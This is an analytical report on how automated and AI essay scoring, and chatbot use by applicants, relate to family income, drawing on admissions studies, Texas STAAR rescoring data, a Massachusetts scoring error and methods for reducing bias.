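Application essays written by a chatbot alone look more like the work of applicants with college-educated parents. Alvero, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Tradeoffs, Applied NLP, and the State-of-the-Art Fallacy*, trained programs to guess an applicant's background from the LIWC measures of the University of California essays. They then ran the programs on about 101,000 essays that four language models had written to the same prompts.

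| Writer | Parents with a college degree | Private high school | Below-median grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real applicants (actual background) | 51% | 14% | 50% |
| GPT-3.5 | 90% | 95% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 77% | 90% | 50% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 88% | 61% | 93% |
| Mistral Small | 74% | 84% | 61% |

The results for grades are a reason not to read too much into the other columns. Real students who have educated parents or attend private schools tend to have better grades, but the programs classified most of the essays from three of the models as written by students with below-median grades. The chatbots' style probably doesn't match that of any real group, but a program that has to choose between two labels will still pick one. The programs were not very accurate even with human essays.

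The models also wrote whole essays from the prompts alone, whereas applicants more often use a chatbot to help with their own material. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which 30 percent of college applicants said they had used generative AI for their personal essays, and a fifth of those had used it to produce a final draft. Editing by a chatbot may hide signs of income in an essay's style but leave those in its content, such as a mention of a night job.

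### Chatbot use and admission by income

*The Digital Divide in Generative AI* (Lee, Borchers and colleagues, 2026) directly compared applicants with and without fee waivers, using 81,663 applications to a highly selective American engineering school from the 2019–20 to 2023–24 cycles. It treated 2023–24 as the first ChatGPT cycle because the chatbot came out only a month before the previous cycle's deadline.

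No one recorded which applicants had used a chatbot, so the researchers estimated it from the text. They had GPT-4o write essays for the same prompts and compared its word patterns with those in essays from before ChatGPT. Each new essay is then treated as a mixture:

$$p(x)=(1-\alpha)\,p_{\text{human}}(x)+\alpha\,p_{\text{LLM}}(x)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability of the essay's words, and $\alpha$ is the share that appears to come from an LLM. An $\alpha$ of 0 means the essay appears to be entirely human-written.

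In the 2023–24 cycle, the average $\alpha$, an estimate of LLM use, was 0.102 for applicants with fee waivers and 0.080 for the others, a difference of 0.15 standard deviations. About 40 percent of each group showed no sign of LLM use. The groups differed more in heavy use: 22.7 percent of fee-waiver applicants and 18.7 percent of the others had an $\alpha$ above 0.13. Lee and colleagues suggest that applicants use chatbots in place of the tutors and essay coaches that some families can't afford. The absolute levels are less certain than the difference, because the method also gave averages of 0.03 to 0.05 in the years before ChatGPT.

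Over the five cycles, the two groups' writing became more alike on simple measures such as word length. The change began before ChatGPT but sped up after 2023. Lee and colleagues published detailed averages for the 10,626 applicants in the last cycle whose essays showed some sign of LLM use. The standardized differences below come from those averages, with those for the PERSUADE school essays included for comparison. Positive values mean higher-income students had the higher average.

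| Feature | School essays | Application essays with signs of LLM use |
|---|---|---|
| Number of words | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Variety of vocabulary (MTLD) | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| Letters per word | 0.31 | −0.01 |

The gap in word length has disappeared. The gap in essay length is only 20 words (621 compared with 601), but it still looks large because most applicants write close to the 650-word limit. At that length, 20 more words would add only about 0.05 points under Rangel and Davalos's scoring formula. The gap in vocabulary variety remains, so applicants with fee waivers may use chatbots differently or get less from them.

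The writing became more similar, but admission rates did not. Lee and colleagues counted applicants as successes if they were admitted outright, admitted conditionally or waitlisted.

| Applicants | Success rate before ChatGPT | Success rate in 2023–24 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a fee waiver | 12.9% | 12.3% | −0.6 |
| Without a fee waiver | 23.6% | 26.3% | +2.7 |
| Gap in points | 10.7 | 14.0 | +3.3 |

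The gap widened even after the researchers adjusted for grades, test scores, type of school and other characteristics. But Lee and colleagues don't claim that chatbots caused this, because much else changed in those years. Colleges dropped test requirements during the pandemic, and the two groups' success rates were already moving apart in 2022. In June 2023 the Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions.

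They also found that applicants whose essays showed more LLM use did worse than others with similar records, and that the difference was larger for those with fee waivers. At an $\alpha$ of 0.13, the odds of success were 22 percent lower than without LLM use for fee-waiver applicants and 11 percent lower for the rest. The gap between the groups is smaller in percentage points. An applicant with a fee waiver and a 15 percent chance of success would lose about 3 points, while one without a waiver and a 28 percent chance would lose about 2.3. The additional reduction in odds for fee-waiver applicants is also uncertain, and at that level of use could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 22 percent.

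These estimates are too small to explain most of the wider gap, even if LLM use caused the lower success rates. Applying each group's penalty to its average use gives a loss of about 2.3 points for fee-waiver applicants and 1.5 for the others. The difference is roughly 0.9 points, or about a quarter of the 3.3-point increase in the gap.

Lee and colleagues suggest two possible explanations for the extra penalty. Readers might be more suspicious of polished writing when the rest of an application suggests a modest background, or applicants with fee waivers might give chatbots simpler instructions and get essays that are easier to recognize as AI writing. A third possibility is that heavy users had weaker applications in ways the data don't record, such as less enthusiastic recommendations. Adding measures of length, vocabulary and complexity to the analysis reduced the extra penalty by only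 7 percent, so most of it must have another cause.

### Are readers punishing AI writing?

Isley and colleagues analyzed 7,462 applications submitted from 2020 to 2025 to an American master's program in public policy. The program required five essays and banned the use of generative AI starting in 2023. GPTZero, a commercial AI detector, flagged almost no essays from before ChatGPT, but in 2025 it classed at least one essay as AI-written for 56 percent of applicants. The share was 69 percent among international applicants and 39 percent among American ones.

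Essays improved over the same period. An LLM rated each essay on seven qualities, and the researchers weighted those ratings to match the judgments of five admissions officers as closely as possible. The combined score correlated at 0.70 with the officers' ratings. Essay scores rose sharply after ChatGPT's release, especially for international applicants. Grammar, style and clarity improved the most, while content, such as evidence of leadership, improved less.

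Still, applicants who submitted AI-written essays were less likely to be admitted. The table shows the change in the chance of admission for each AI-written essay in 2023 and 2024.

| Comparison | Change per AI-written essay |
|---|---|
| All applicants, no adjustment | −7.7 points |
| Applicants with similar records | −1.5 points |
| Similar records and similar essay quality | −2.6 points |

Most of the raw difference comes from other weaknesses in the applications. The penalty grows again when comparing essays of equal quality, because AI-written essays were better on average, which partly offset the penalty. Applicants who used AI submitted an average of 2.3 AI-written essays, so the typical user lost between 3.5 and 6 points. The adjustment covered hundreds of details from the application files, but something it missed could still account for part of the penalty.

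The program didn't screen essays with a detector, so any penalty for AI use had to come from the readers' suspicions. Isley and colleagues asked each of the five officers to guess whether up to 100 essays, half of them AI-written, came from a person or a machine. The officers did better than chance, with an AUC of 0.70. They gave lower ratings to essays they suspected were AI-written, even after the researchers adjusted for the LLM's quality ratings. After the researchers accounted for suspicion, the ratings didn't clearly depend on whether AI had written the essay.

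Applicants who write their own essays can therefore lose points too. GPTZero did not flag about a third of the essays that the officers thought were AI-written. If only one essay in five had been AI-written and the officers had been equally accurate, about two-thirds of their suspicions would have been wrong. But they would probably suspect fewer essays if they expected fewer to be AI-written.

Isley and colleagues report no results by family income. Nationality is a weak proxy for it, since international applicants to an American master's program may come from rich or poor families. The findings of Isley and colleagues make it more plausible that readers caused some of the penalty at the engineering school, but they can't show whether readers judge low-income applicants more harshly. To test that, researchers could give admissions officers the same polished essay with and without a fee waiver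 in the file.

Applicants often can't tell what AI use a college allows or how it checks for it. *AI Literacy and the New Admissions Disadvantage* (Anderson, 2026) calls for admissions offices to publish their policies and procedures for detecting AI. Anderson teaches writing to low-income applicants who would be the first in their families to attend college.

Before ChatGPT, fluent writing was better evidence of a skilled or well-supported writer. An AI reader trained on human scores from that period could give an AI-edited essay full credit, while a human reader suspicious of its polish might score it several points lower. At Virginia Tech, a large enough gap between the two scores would send the essay to a second human reader, whose own suspicions could then decide the score.

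## What happens to students whose automated scores count?

Colleges that use AI to read applications say people still make the final decisions. On Texas's school tests, a scoring engine gives most written answers their final score, which counts toward whether a student passes. Even a small bias can matter there, because many students score close to a pass mark.

### A small bias at a pass mark

Suppose an engine lowers every score in a group by 0.1 standard deviations. Students who would have passed by less than that now fail. If the group's scores follow a bell curve and the pass mark is $m$ standard deviations from the group's average, the extra share who fail is

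$$\Phi(m+0.1)-\Phi(m)$$

Here $\Phi(m)$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below $m$, which is negative when the mark is below the average.

| Pass mark | Fail without the bias | Fail with the bias | Extra failures per 100 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the group's average | 50.0% | 54.0% | 4.0 |
| 0.7 standard deviations below | 24.2% | 27.4% | 3.2 |
| 1 standard deviation below | 15.9% | 18.4% | 2.5 |

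A common shortcut, multiplying the shift by the height of the curve at the mark, gives 2.4 for the last row.

The first two rows are close to real marks in Texas. The Texas Education Agency's *2025 STAAR Results* (2025) reports that 49 percent of third graders reached "Meets" in reading in 2025 and 76 percent reached "Approaches". Texas Public Radio's *STAAR scores are out* (2026) explains that "Approaches" is the lowest passing level.

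An engine that lowers every score by the same amount can still raise the failure rate more among low-income students, because a larger share of them score just above the pass mark. Suppose the pass mark is 0.7 standard deviations below the overall average, low-income students average 0.3 below it, and other students average 0.4 above it. If the engine lowers every score by 0.1 standard deviations, about 3.8 more of every 100 low-income students will fail, compared with 2.3 more of every 100 other students.

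These figures apply to a bias in the whole test score, but an essay is only part of a test. The Texas essay is worth up to 10 points. If essay scores had a standard deviation of 3 points and total scores had one of 10, a bias of 0.1 standard deviations on the essay would lower the total by only 0.03 standard deviations. If the passing mark were at the average score, about 1.2 more students in 100 would fail.

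For a single student, ordinary scoring errors can easily outweigh a bias this small. But random errors mostly cancel out across a school with hundreds of students, while a bias in one direction remains. Schools with many low-income students would therefore lose the most if the engine scored those students too low.

### How Texas uses its engine

Texas began automated scoring in December 2023, after redesigning its STAAR tests (State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness) to include six to seven times as many written answers. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the state hired about 6,000 temporary scorers in 2023 and expected to need fewer than 2,000 the next year.

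The state defends the engine mainly on cost and speed. In *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026), a spokesperson said that scoring essays by hand would take four to five times as many people, cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year and delay results. More than 3.2 million students took the reading tests in spring 2026, according to *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (San Angelo LIVE!, 2026). The extra cost would be about $5 or $6 per student, or less if the estimate also covers other subjects.

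The engine scores every answer first, and at least a quarter then go to people, whose scores replace the engine's. Some of these are chosen at random, and others are answers the engine scored with "low confidence," often because they are on the border between two score points, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023). People score all the answers on the Spanish-language tests.

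Some essays get a zero without anyone reading them. In spring 2024, the engine gave a zero to essays of eight words or fewer and to those that mostly copied the reading passage or instructions. These rules applied to 15 percent of third-grade essays and about 9 percent of essays across all grades. A third grader who can barely type could get a zero under the eight-word rule, although a human reader would probably give such a short essay a zero too. The Texas Education Agency did not report these zeros by income.

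The agency used a random sample of essays to compare the engine's scores with human readers' scores for economically disadvantaged students. On average, the engine's scores for these students matched the readers' for language conventions and were 0.03 standard deviations higher for ideas. In third grade, the engine scored conventions lower than readers did, by 0.15 standard deviations for White students and 0.08 for disadvantaged students.

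There is no sign that the engine lowered disadvantaged students' average essay scores in 2024 compared with human scoring. However, the agency did not compare students who had received the same human score, and its comparison cannot detect a bias that the engine shares with human readers.

### What the rescoring figures show

Districts have nevertheless challenged far more scores each year. The table combines Menchaca's figures with a July 2025 count from the Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025). The state was still reviewing some requests at the time of that count.

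| Reading tests | Rescoring requests | Scores that changed | Share of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2024 | 2,758 | Not reported | Not reported |
| 2025 | 21,620 | Nearly 6,200 so far | About 28% |
| Spring 2026 | 64,489 | More than 13,300 | About 21% |

Dallas says it asked for reviews of more than 4,600 answers in 2024, more than the statewide total in the table. The two figures probably cover different tests or were counted differently.

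Of the scores that rose in 2026, computers had originally given 58 percent and people 42 percent. That may look bad for the computers, but they also do most of the scoring. If the engine produced 71.8 percent of final scores and people 28.2 percent, as in spring 2024, the rate at which human scores later rose, relative to the rate for engine scores, was

$$\frac{0.42/0.282}{0.58/0.718}\approx1.8$$

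A score from a person was roughly twice as likely to go up later as a score from the engine, or about 2.2 times as likely if the split was exactly 75 to 25.

Human readers get many of the essays that are hardest to score. On essays the engine sent to people because its confidence was low, two human readers gave the same rubric score about 12 percentage points less often than on the random sample. Scores for such essays are more likely to change no matter who rereads them, so people are not necessarily less accurate than the engine.

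Districts also choose which tests to send, and they have good reason to pick students who are close to a pass mark or whose essays look better than their scores. The reported figures don't include how many requests concerned engine scores, so we can't calculate separate success rates for engine and human scores. Even those rates would apply only to the tests districts selected.

Finally, the state never lowers a score after a review, so random disagreement between scorers can only raise scores. In the 2024 random sample, the engine's score for ideas matched the final human score on about 54 percent of essays. If the engine's score was too low in half of the mismatches, a second reading would raise about 23 percent of the scores even without any bias, which is close to the 21 percent of review requests that succeeded in 2026. The comparison is rough because requests can also concern short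 answers, on which scorers agree more often.

The third-grade results from 2025 are harder to explain this way. Dallas sent about 450 third-grade tests for rescoring, and 85 percent received higher scores. In nearly 40 percent of cases, the score rose by at least 4 points out of 10. Statewide, scores rose on about 70 percent of the third-grade tests that districts submitted. Careful selection could account for some of this, but increases that large and frequent suggest a problem with the original scoring of at least some third-grade essays.

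In July 2025, a Texas court ruled against districts that had sued the state over the tests. Chief Justice Scott Brister wrote that rescoring could show whether the engine and a human agreed, "but not necessarily which one was 'right.'" The districts had also cited the large number of essays that received zeros. Andrew Ho, a Harvard professor who advises Texas on testing, testified that the evidence pointed to a real decline in achievement.

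### Who gets a second reading

A parent can ask for a rescore, but district staff have to submit the request. The state charges $50 if the score does not improve. Districts must include a purchase order number, and the state bills them rather than schools, according to the Texas Education Agency's *Reporting Events*. Whether a family pays may therefore depend on the district.

More than 250 of Texas's roughly 1,200 districts and charter networks requested rescoring in 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Texas STAAR Rescoring Requests Nearly Triple as Schools Challenge Computer Grading* (2026) reports that Dallas submitted more than 5,100 reading tests and 34 percent came back with higher scores. The state charges $50 per test but waives the fee if the score rises, so Dallas would owe about $170,000, or roughly $100 for every score that rose. According to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram, the Arlington district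 spent over $200,000 on more than 4,000 tests, which is about the full fee before any waivers.

Few low-income families could take that risk themselves. At the statewide success rate, a parent paying for one request would have about a four-in-five chance of losing the $50. Most students at Thomas Jefferson High School in Dallas come from low-income families, and its principal, Ben Jones, told reporters in 2025 that parents there were unlikely to pay. The district sent 59 of his students' tests for rescoring, and 22 received higher scores.

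Seven of those students went from failing their English test to passing. Some avoided a remedial class, one could stay in an athletics period with the basketball team, and another had room for an extra advanced course. The new results arrived weeks after the school year ended.

Districts have their own reasons to request rescoring. Test results help determine each school's rating from A to F, and years of low ratings can allow the state to replace an elected school board. Dallas officials estimated that rescoring in 2026 helped five schools get better ratings. North East, another district, reviewed its students' scores and decided that requesting rescoring would not improve the scores or its schools' ratings. A student whose score wouldn't affect a rating may therefore be less likely to get a second reading, even if the original score was wrong.

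Since December 2025, Texas has had people rescore essays, without a request or fee, when a student is within one point of the next performance level (Texas Education Agency, 2026). This should help low-income students whose districts would not have paid for rescoring. A student whose total was 3 points short of passing would not qualify, even if the essay deserved 4 more points. Some of the Dallas third graders may have been in this position.

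A wider review can reach students whose districts never request one. In September 2026, The Texas Tribune reported on the state's annual review of very short typed answers, such as a number or a phrase. The review covered more than 1.6 million exams and raised scores on about 1.7 percent of them, or roughly 27,000. The engine had not scored any of these answers, so the errors don't measure its accuracy. But the review corrected about twice as many exams as districts' requests did that spring.

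The reported figures on requests and raised scores aren't broken down by family income, so they can't show whether low-income students get fewer second readings than others with equally doubtful scores. Dallas shows that a district can cover the fee for families who can't pay it, but no one has published a statewide comparison of low-income students with others. The state already records which students are economically disadvantaged, so it could report requests and raised scores for each group.

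### The scoring error in Massachusetts

In 2025, a temporary technical problem caused an AI system to give wrong scores to about 1,400 of 750,000 essays on Massachusetts's MCAS tests, or about one in 540, according to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025). The state said the problem affected one or two students in each of 145 districts, but 1,400 essays across 145 districts would average nearly ten per district. The state's figure may include only students whose final results changed.

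A teacher in Lowell noticed the problem in mid-July while checking preliminary results, according to a summary of the article. One essay's score rose from 0 to 6 out of 7 when a person read it again. Cognia, the testing contractor, rescored the affected essays and rechecked random batches of others, and the problem was resolved by early August.

Neither account links the error to income or compares the affected students with the rest. A technical fault could affect essays at random or affect some types more than others, so ruling out a link to income would require the affected students' records. The case does show that an engine can get an individual essay's score very wrong even when nearly all its scores are unaffected.

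### Which rules apply

The European Union has the most specific legal rules. Its AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they evaluate learning outcomes or determine admission to education. Their developers will have to examine training data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, document how the system works, test its accuracy and make human oversight possible. Public bodies will also have to assess how a system will affect people's fundamental rights before they use it.

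The Act makes an exception for some tools that only check decisions people have already made. One example in its introductory text is software that looks for inconsistencies in a teacher's past grading. An engine that produces a student's final score would not fit that example. The Act can also apply to a company outside the EU if it sells its system there or its scores are used there, so the rules could cover some international language tests.

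These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for systems with listed uses such as education, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

American federal law has no comparable rules for scoring engines. The Every Student Succeeds Act requires state tests to be valid and reliable, and it requires states to report test results, but not rescoring, separately for economically disadvantaged students. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bans discrimination by race, color or national origin in federally funded programs, but it does not mention income. In a 1973 case about school funding in Texas, the Supreme Court declined to give poverty the special constitutional protection it gives race.

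A low-income student in Texas would therefore probably have to argue that the engine is inaccurate or discriminates by race, rather than that it is unfair to poor students. The districts' lawsuit shows how hard the argument about accuracy can be to win. In summer 2025, a bill in the Texas House would have banned AI scoring of written answers on the state test, but the engine was still scoring them in spring 2026.

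## What can weaken the link between income and score?

Testers can change the scoring model, the human scores it learns from, the test itself, or what happens after scoring. Researchers have experimented most with the scoring model, but the experiments that report how much a gap shrank looked at gaps by race or language, so their results may not apply to family income.

### Removing or capping length

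Dropping word count from a scoring engine doesn't remove the effect of length, because other features can also reflect length, as they did in e-rater. A more thorough method estimates how much length adds to a score and subtracts that amount. *From Sub-Ability Diagnosis to Human-Aligned Generation* (2025) describes this correction for LLMs that judge other models' writing. The researchers fit a regression that predicts the judge's score from the text's length and source, then set the weight on length to zero.

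In Rangel and Davalos's fitted formula, this would erase the whole difference in predicted score between Anna and Beth, the invented students who make the same argument in 600 and 350 words. It would also remove about 0.28 points from the predicted gap between average-length essays by higher-income and low-income students in PERSUADE.

The cost is lower agreement with human readers. In Rangel and Davalos's data, human scores had a correlation of 0.73 with length. The typical LLM grader's scores had a correlation of 0.42 with length and 0.53 with human scores. These three figures are enough to estimate what happens as length is taken out:

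| Score | Estimated correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
| LLM score combined with length | 0.77 |
| LLM score alone | 0.53 |
| LLM score with everything related to length removed | 0.25 |

The last row comes from

$$\frac{0.53-0.73\times0.42}{\sqrt{1-0.42^2}}\approx0.25$$

Without length as a cue, small models would lose even more agreement with human readers. In *How Far Can Sub-3B Open Language Models Go in Zero-Shot Essay Scoring* (2026), predicting scores from length alone gave a QWK of 0.523, higher than any of the small LLMs reached. Some of the lost agreement may not matter, since readers may give length too much credit, but some of it reflects real fluency.

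Capping the number of words that count toward the score is a compromise between rewarding length and ignoring it. Suppose Rangel and Davalos's formula counted no more than 400 words. If the LLM graders gave both essays a 3, Anna's result would be 3.13 and Beth's 2.94, so both would get a final score of 3. Without the cap, Anna would get a 4. Students would still earn credit for writing enough to develop a point, but those who type too slowly to reach 400 words would lose some of that credit.

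Another approach is to score quality per word. *Penalizing Length* (2025) trained a translation-rating program to predict errors per unit of length, then multiplied by length to get the total. This reduced the bias against long texts with little loss of accuracy. The method would suit a score for grammar better than a score for ideas, because the quality of an essay's argument can't be measured by counting errors.

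Switching to an LLM grader may also reduce the credit for length, but not reliably. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) found that an LLM relied on length less than human readers did in one collection of essays, but more than they did in another, written by English learners. The larger problem was that the LLMs were too strict. Adding the same number of points to every score would fix that but leave the gap between groups unchanged.

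### Training the engine differently

Most engines learn by minimizing their average error over all the training essays, so rare kinds of essay have little influence. *BRIDGE the Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied short answers on California's grade 8 science test, where high-scoring English learners wrote fewer than 1 percent of the answers. An engine trained on such data learns what a good answer looks like almost entirely from fluent speakers.

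Reweighting makes errors on a group's essays count for more. The engine minimizes

$$\sum_i w_{g(i)}\,(M_i-H_i)^2$$

where $M_i$ and $H_i$ are the machine and human scores of essay $i$, and $w_{g(i)}$ is the weight for the writer's group. Fan and Yun (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Automated Essay Scoring for ESL Learners via Contrastive Learning*, gave English learners' essays about 6.5 times the usual weight, which reduced the gap by only 9 percent.

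They had more success training a neural network on matched pairs of essays. They trained it to give similar internal numbers to essays from different language groups with the same human score, and dissimilar numbers to essays with clearly different scores. But many of the English learners' essays came from a separate collection with its own proficiency scores, so the same score may not mean the same quality in both groups.

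To make up for the shortage of high-scoring answers by English learners, Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o to rewrite fluent speakers' high-scoring answers, each in the language patterns of a real English learner. A second model discarded rewrites that looked artificial. The scoring engine had widened the gap found in human scores, and adding 20 of these answers per question removed more than half of that increase. Copying the few real examples had no effect on average. The approach assumes that style isn't part of the skill being tested, which is reasonable for science answers but doubtful for essays.

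In *On the Representation of Racial and Ethnic Subgroups in AI-Generated Texts*, Badola, Zhang and Li (2026) tried something similar at ETS with PERSUADE essays. They showed GPT-4 and GPT-4o five essays that had the same score and were written by students of one race. They then asked the models to guess the writers' race and write new essays in the same style for a given score. The guesses were right for only about a third of the new essays. The researchers then added new essays for every group except White students to the 10,875 real training essays.

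The original engine had scored every group too high, by 0.15 standard deviations overall. The new essays reduced this error to between −0.01 and 0.06, but did not shrink the differences between groups. Subtracting a constant from every score would have corrected the average just as well. Badola and colleagues don't know why the new essays helped. They may have weakened the link between length and score in the training data, because GPT-4's essays were much shorter than the students' but had higher scores on average.

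Developers can also add a penalty for unfairness to the quantity the engine minimizes. In simplified form, Yao, Haberman and Zhang (2019), in *Penalized Best Linear Prediction of True Test Scores*, minimize

$$E\big[(M-T)^2\big]+\lambda\sum_g p_g\,\big(E[M-T\mid g]\big)^2$$

Here $T$ is the true score, $p_g$ is group $g$'s share of test takers, and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy to give up for equal treatment. The program uses the same formula for every test taker, so it needs no information about anyone's background when it scores an essay. In *Prediction of Writing True Scores in Automated Scoring of Essays* (2019), the same researchers report that the penalty effectively reduced differences between groups on the TOEFL, the GRE and a test for future teachers.

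Adversarial training penalizes the scoring network whenever a second network correctly predicts the writer's group from the scoring network's internal numbers. Fan and Yun found that this reduced the gap by 31 percent but also reduced accuracy.

| Method | Groups compared | Gap before and after | QWK before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting (Fan and Yun) | English learners and native speakers | 0.103 → 0.094 | 0.728 → 0.732 |
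| Adversarial training (Fan and Yun) | English learners and native speakers | 0.103 → 0.071 | 0.728 → 0.701 |
| Matched pairs (Fan and Yun) | English learners and native speakers | 0.103 → 0.062 | 0.728 → 0.756 |
| Synthetic answers (Wang and colleagues, average of five questions) | English learners and others | 0.014 → 0.005 | 0.933 → 0.932 |
| Synthetic essays (Badola and colleagues) | Five racial groups | 0.03 → 0.03 to 0.07 | 0.826 → 0.825 to 0.833 |

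The gaps can be compared only within a study, because each study uses a different unit. Fan and Yun report theirs as a share of the score scale among high-scoring essays, Wang and colleagues in points on a scale of 0 to 2, and Badola and colleagues in standard deviations.

A shortage of essays is a smaller problem for income than for language. Low-income students wrote 46 percent of the PERSUADE essays with a recorded economic status, so reweighting by income would change less than reweighting by language. High-scoring essays by low-income students are rarer, and developers could collect more of them. Representative data still matter. In *Fairness in Automated Essay Scoring*, Schaller, Ding and colleagues (2024) trained engines on German essays by students at only some levels of cognitive ability and found very low accuracy for the students left out.

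Developers should also be careful about eliminating the conditional gap, which is the difference in engine scores between income groups among students with the same human score. Random error in human scores would produce a gap of about 0.09 standard deviations in PERSUADE even if the engine were unbiased. Closing that gap would mean scoring low-income students slightly too high.

### Erasing the signs of income

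The list of numbers, $h$, that a neural network makes from an essay can contain clues to family background. *LEACE* (2023) removes such clues while changing the list as little as possible. For two groups, the method amounts to

$$h'=h-\delta\,\frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}$$

where $\mu$ is the average list, $\delta$ is the difference between the two groups' averages, and $\Sigma$ records how the numbers vary together. Afterward both groups have the same average, and no program that relies on a weighted sum of the numbers can tell them apart.

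That guarantee is a problem for scoring essays, because the score is often a weighted sum of $h$. If both groups have the same average $h$, they also have the same average score. Erasing economic status from a PERSUADE engine would therefore close the whole 0.67-point gap, including any part that comes from better writing. Developers could instead calculate $\delta$ only from essays with the same human score, which would leave most of the gap in place.

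Erasure can also be incomplete. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) tested it on lists of numbers that represent single words. After LEACE, a program could still identify a word's gender 96 percent of the time using patterns more complicated than weighted sums. Stronger methods lowered this to about 53 percent, close to guessing, but one of them reduced the match with human judgments of word similarity from 0.70 to 0.57. *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026) describes a method that removes clues without group labels. This would help testers who have no income data, but it also involves a trade-off between fairness and usefulness.

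### Better human scores

None of these methods corrects a bias that human readers share. Testing programs can prevent some biases cheaply by hiding students' names and schools and by assigning essays to readers at random, so that low-income students' essays are no more likely than others to go to stricter readers. Readers may still infer a writer's background from the text, as GPT-4o often could in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*.

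Using four readers instead of two would reduce random error, raising the reliability of PERSUADE scores from about 0.85 to 0.92, but it would not reduce a bias that all four share.

Training readers might reduce shared biases. ETS trained GRE readers to look past memorized text, and a testing program could similarly teach readers to ignore padding or harmless informal wording. To check whether the training worked, the program could give trained and untrained readers two versions of the same essay that differ only in padding or informal wording.

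The best check is a measure of writing from outside the test, such as coursework that students had weeks to finish and that was marked by people who don't know them. Kwako, Wan and colleagues made a partial check of this kind in *Does BERT Exacerbate Gender or L1 Biases in Automated English Speaking Assessment?* by comparing test takers of similar overall English proficiency. They found differences between native-language groups, and BERT scoring made those differences larger. Coursework has a confound too, because some students get help from parents or tutors.

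### Changes to the test and to preparation

*Realizing Fairness Through Accessibility for All Test Takers and for Specific Groups* (2026), a chapter in a measurement handbook, discusses students living in poverty alongside English learners and students with disabilities. Testing programs already give many students in the last two groups extra time or other support.

Giving everyone more time should weaken the influence of writing speed. In Perelman's comparisons, essay length explained much less of the variation in scores when tests allowed more time. But extra time only helps students who run out of it, and some low-income students may stop early because they have nothing more to say. A state could test whether extra time narrows the score gap between richer and poorer students by randomly assigning students 30 or 60 minutes and comparing the gap in the two groups.

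Typing practice is cheap and teaches a useful skill. It probably wouldn't narrow the score gap much among eighth graders, since differences in computer use explained only about 5 percent of the link between lunch eligibility and scores on the 2011 NAEP test. Fourth graders may gain more, because they wrote far less on computers than on paper. Schools could let young children choose paper. Madnani and colleagues say that test takers need comparable equipment, which a state can arrange more easily than equal experience.

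Several short tasks assess each student more fairly than one essay, but they may make the income gap look larger. Suppose half the variation in scores on one essay comes from luck with the topic or reader, and income groups differ by 0.42 standard deviations. Averaging four essays would leave the gap in points unchanged but shrink the standard deviation, so the standardized gap would grow to about 0.53. Varied tasks could still make coaching less effective, because a memorized template for one kind of question may not fit another.

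Free preparation can narrow the score gap only if low-income students use it. Suppose coaching raises scores by half a point, and a free course increases the share of students who get coaching from 30 to 60 percent among higher-income students but only from 10 to 30 percent among low-income students. Coaching's contribution to the gap would grow from 0.10 to 0.15 points. If both shares rose to 60 percent, coaching would add nothing to the gap.

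Test preparation courses taught at school seem the best way to weaken the link. In the 1992 survey that Buchmann and colleagues analyzed, they were the only kind of intensive SAT preparation whose use was not clearly linked to family income, and their estimated benefit was nearly as large as that of private courses.

### Second readings and published audits

Automatically having a person reread essays from students near the pass mark focuses human effort where an error matters most. The main choice is how close to the mark a student must be to qualify. Suppose errors in essay scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and a student deserves exactly the passing total. About one time in four, an error would leave the student more than a point short, outside the one-point range that Texas now rescores. With a three-point range, an error would leave the student outside the range about 2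 percent of the time. If total scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and the pass mark is near the average, each extra point of range would add about 4 percent of all students to the group being rescored.

Rescoring only the essays of students just below the passing mark also raises the pass rate when errors are random, because nobody rereads the essays of students who passed by luck. A state might accept that if it considers wrongly failing a student worse than wrongly passing one.

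Texas could waive its $50 rescoring fee for students it already records as economically disadvantaged. A parent or district would still have to notice a doubtful score and request a rescore, so automatic reviews would reach more of these students.

Published audits would show whether these measures weaken the link between income and score. The Hechinger Report published an ETS comparison of human and GPT-4o scores by race, corrected for randomness in the human ratings. The comparison showed that GPT-4o penalized Asian American students more than other groups. A testing program could publish the same table by income, along with each group's share of automatic zeros, rescoring requests and raised scores.

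An audit also needs a rule for deciding what to do about a gap. Poe and Cogan (2016), in *Civil Rights and Writing Assessment*, propose borrowing disparate impact from civil rights law. Under this standard, a test that puts one group at a disadvantage must serve a real educational purpose, and there must be no equally good alternative that does less harm. A state could apply the standard to income even where the law doesn't require it. If a capped-length engine predicted later writing as well as the current one and produced a smaller gap, the state would have to switch.

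Testers without income data can check whether similar essays get similar scores. Doewes, Saxena and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Fairness Evaluation for Automated Essay Scoring System*, require that two essays' scores differ by no more than the distance between their texts. This check works poorly for detecting a link between income and score, because differences in length and dialect can add to that distance. A scoring system could therefore give two students different scores for the same argument and still pass the check.

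### Equal averages or human scores?

Corrections can aim for equal average scores in both income groups or for scores that match human readers, but either target can be wrong. Suppose the gap in human scores is the sum of a real difference in skill, $q$, and a bias, $b$. Forcing equal averages removes both, so the resulting gap is wrong by $q$. Matching human readers keeps both, so the gap is wrong by $b$. Equal averages are closer to the truth only if bias makes up more than half of the human gap.

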